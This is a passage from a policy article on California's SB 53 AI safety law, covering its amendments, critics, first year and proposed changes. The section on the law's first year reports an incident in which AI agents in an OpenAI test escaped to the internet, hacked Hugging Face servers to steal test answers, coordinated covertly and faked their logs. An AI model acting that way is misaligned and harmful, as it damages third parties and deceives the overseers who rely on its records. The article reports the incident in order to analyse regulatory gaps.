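Supporters of the final version saw it as a way to learn about AI risks before regulating them more strictly. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor, called it "evidence-generating policy". Published safety plans could also help courts decide what counts as reasonable care if someone sues a developer. Even Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, thought the bill was worth doing, though he doubted that it addressed what most Americans worry about.

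The San Francisco Public Press published the most detailed criticism. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, argued that legislators had given up safety and liability provisions under industry pressure. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to civilization, told the Public Press that the theft of a model's weights should be a "huge red flag" for the authorities. A thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards, so a rule that requires a report only after an injury may alert the state too late. New York's bill, by contrast, required a report when an incident showed an increased risk of critical harm.

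Some of the newspaper's other criticisms go too far. For example, it divided the $1 million maximum penalty by 50 deaths to get a price of $20,000 per life, but the penalty is for breaking the law's rules, and SB 53 creates no new liability for the harm itself. A company that followed its framework and still contributed to a disaster would owe nothing under SB 53, although victims could sue under existing laws.

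Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, made a similar case about insiders. The article is right that the law leaves out contractors and most employees. It also presents the law as giving no protection before harm occurs, though it acknowledges an exception for predicted catastrophes. That exception is important because a covered employee needs only "reasonable cause" to believe that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger. The employee does not have to prove that a disaster will happen, although Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said whistleblowers would need a "crystal ball".

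The best defense of the amendments is that Newsom vetoed the stricter bill and signed the weaker one. This is a good argument for leaving out liability and the power to block a release. It is less convincing for removing the audits, which Newsom's advisers had recommended and which would not have started for more than four years. The governor's office took part in the discussions, so he may have wanted the audits removed, but there is no public evidence that he would have vetoed the bill over them.

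### The law's first year

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that did not comply. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Wiener responded to the order in February, saying his law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Companies had feared a patchwork of state laws, but by late 2026 SB 53 had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

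A hacking incident at OpenAI exposed a gap in the law that summer. OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test on AI agents, programs that pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision. The agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the open-source AI platform, to steal the test answers. About 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and used it to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs.

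OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Jonathan Snow of the state Office of Emergency Services told an August 10 hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had been killed or injured, so only the rule on deceptive models could have applied, and that rule excludes tests designed to provoke deception. It is debatable whether a hacking test in which the agents faked their logs falls under that exclusion.

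The public learned the details because OpenAI disclosed the incident and let outside researchers investigate on its own terms. The researchers could study only 18 days, though the company had detected irregular activity more than a month earlier. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A mandatory audit might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given OpenAI less control over what the auditors could ask. At the same hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

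Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though he did not claim it would have prevented it. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he said. SB 1047 had broader duties, but its audits were to begin only in 2026, so a developer might not have completed one by June. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still thought federal regulation was better. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated."

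OpenAI and Newsom had both resisted stricter rules but later asked for them. In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A year earlier, it had wanted other governments' rules to count instead. In mid-September, Newsom told Politico that he might call a special legislative session on AI. He then ordered two state agencies to recommend, by November 16, how to require outside safety evaluators, independent checks of companies' frameworks, a "kill switch" and reports of a wider range of loss-of-control incidents (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order did not itself impose any of these duties, but it reopened the question of audits, which legislators had dropped from SB 53, and of the shutdown requirement, which Newsom had vetoed with SB 1047.

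*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 12 co-authors, calls SB 53 "a critical first step". It recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Cuéllar, a co-author who has since joined Anthropic, helped lead the working group, so the report partly assesses his own ideas. The report's call for better incident reporting nonetheless agrees with what the law's critics had said in 2025.

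Wiener will not be in the state Senate to write the next version. San Francisco voters elected him to Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November 2026, CBS News reported in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. He beat Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed. His backers spent at least $18 million and Chan's spent $5 million, according to *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026). Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to support him, although OpenAI had opposed his first AI bill and tried to get around his second.
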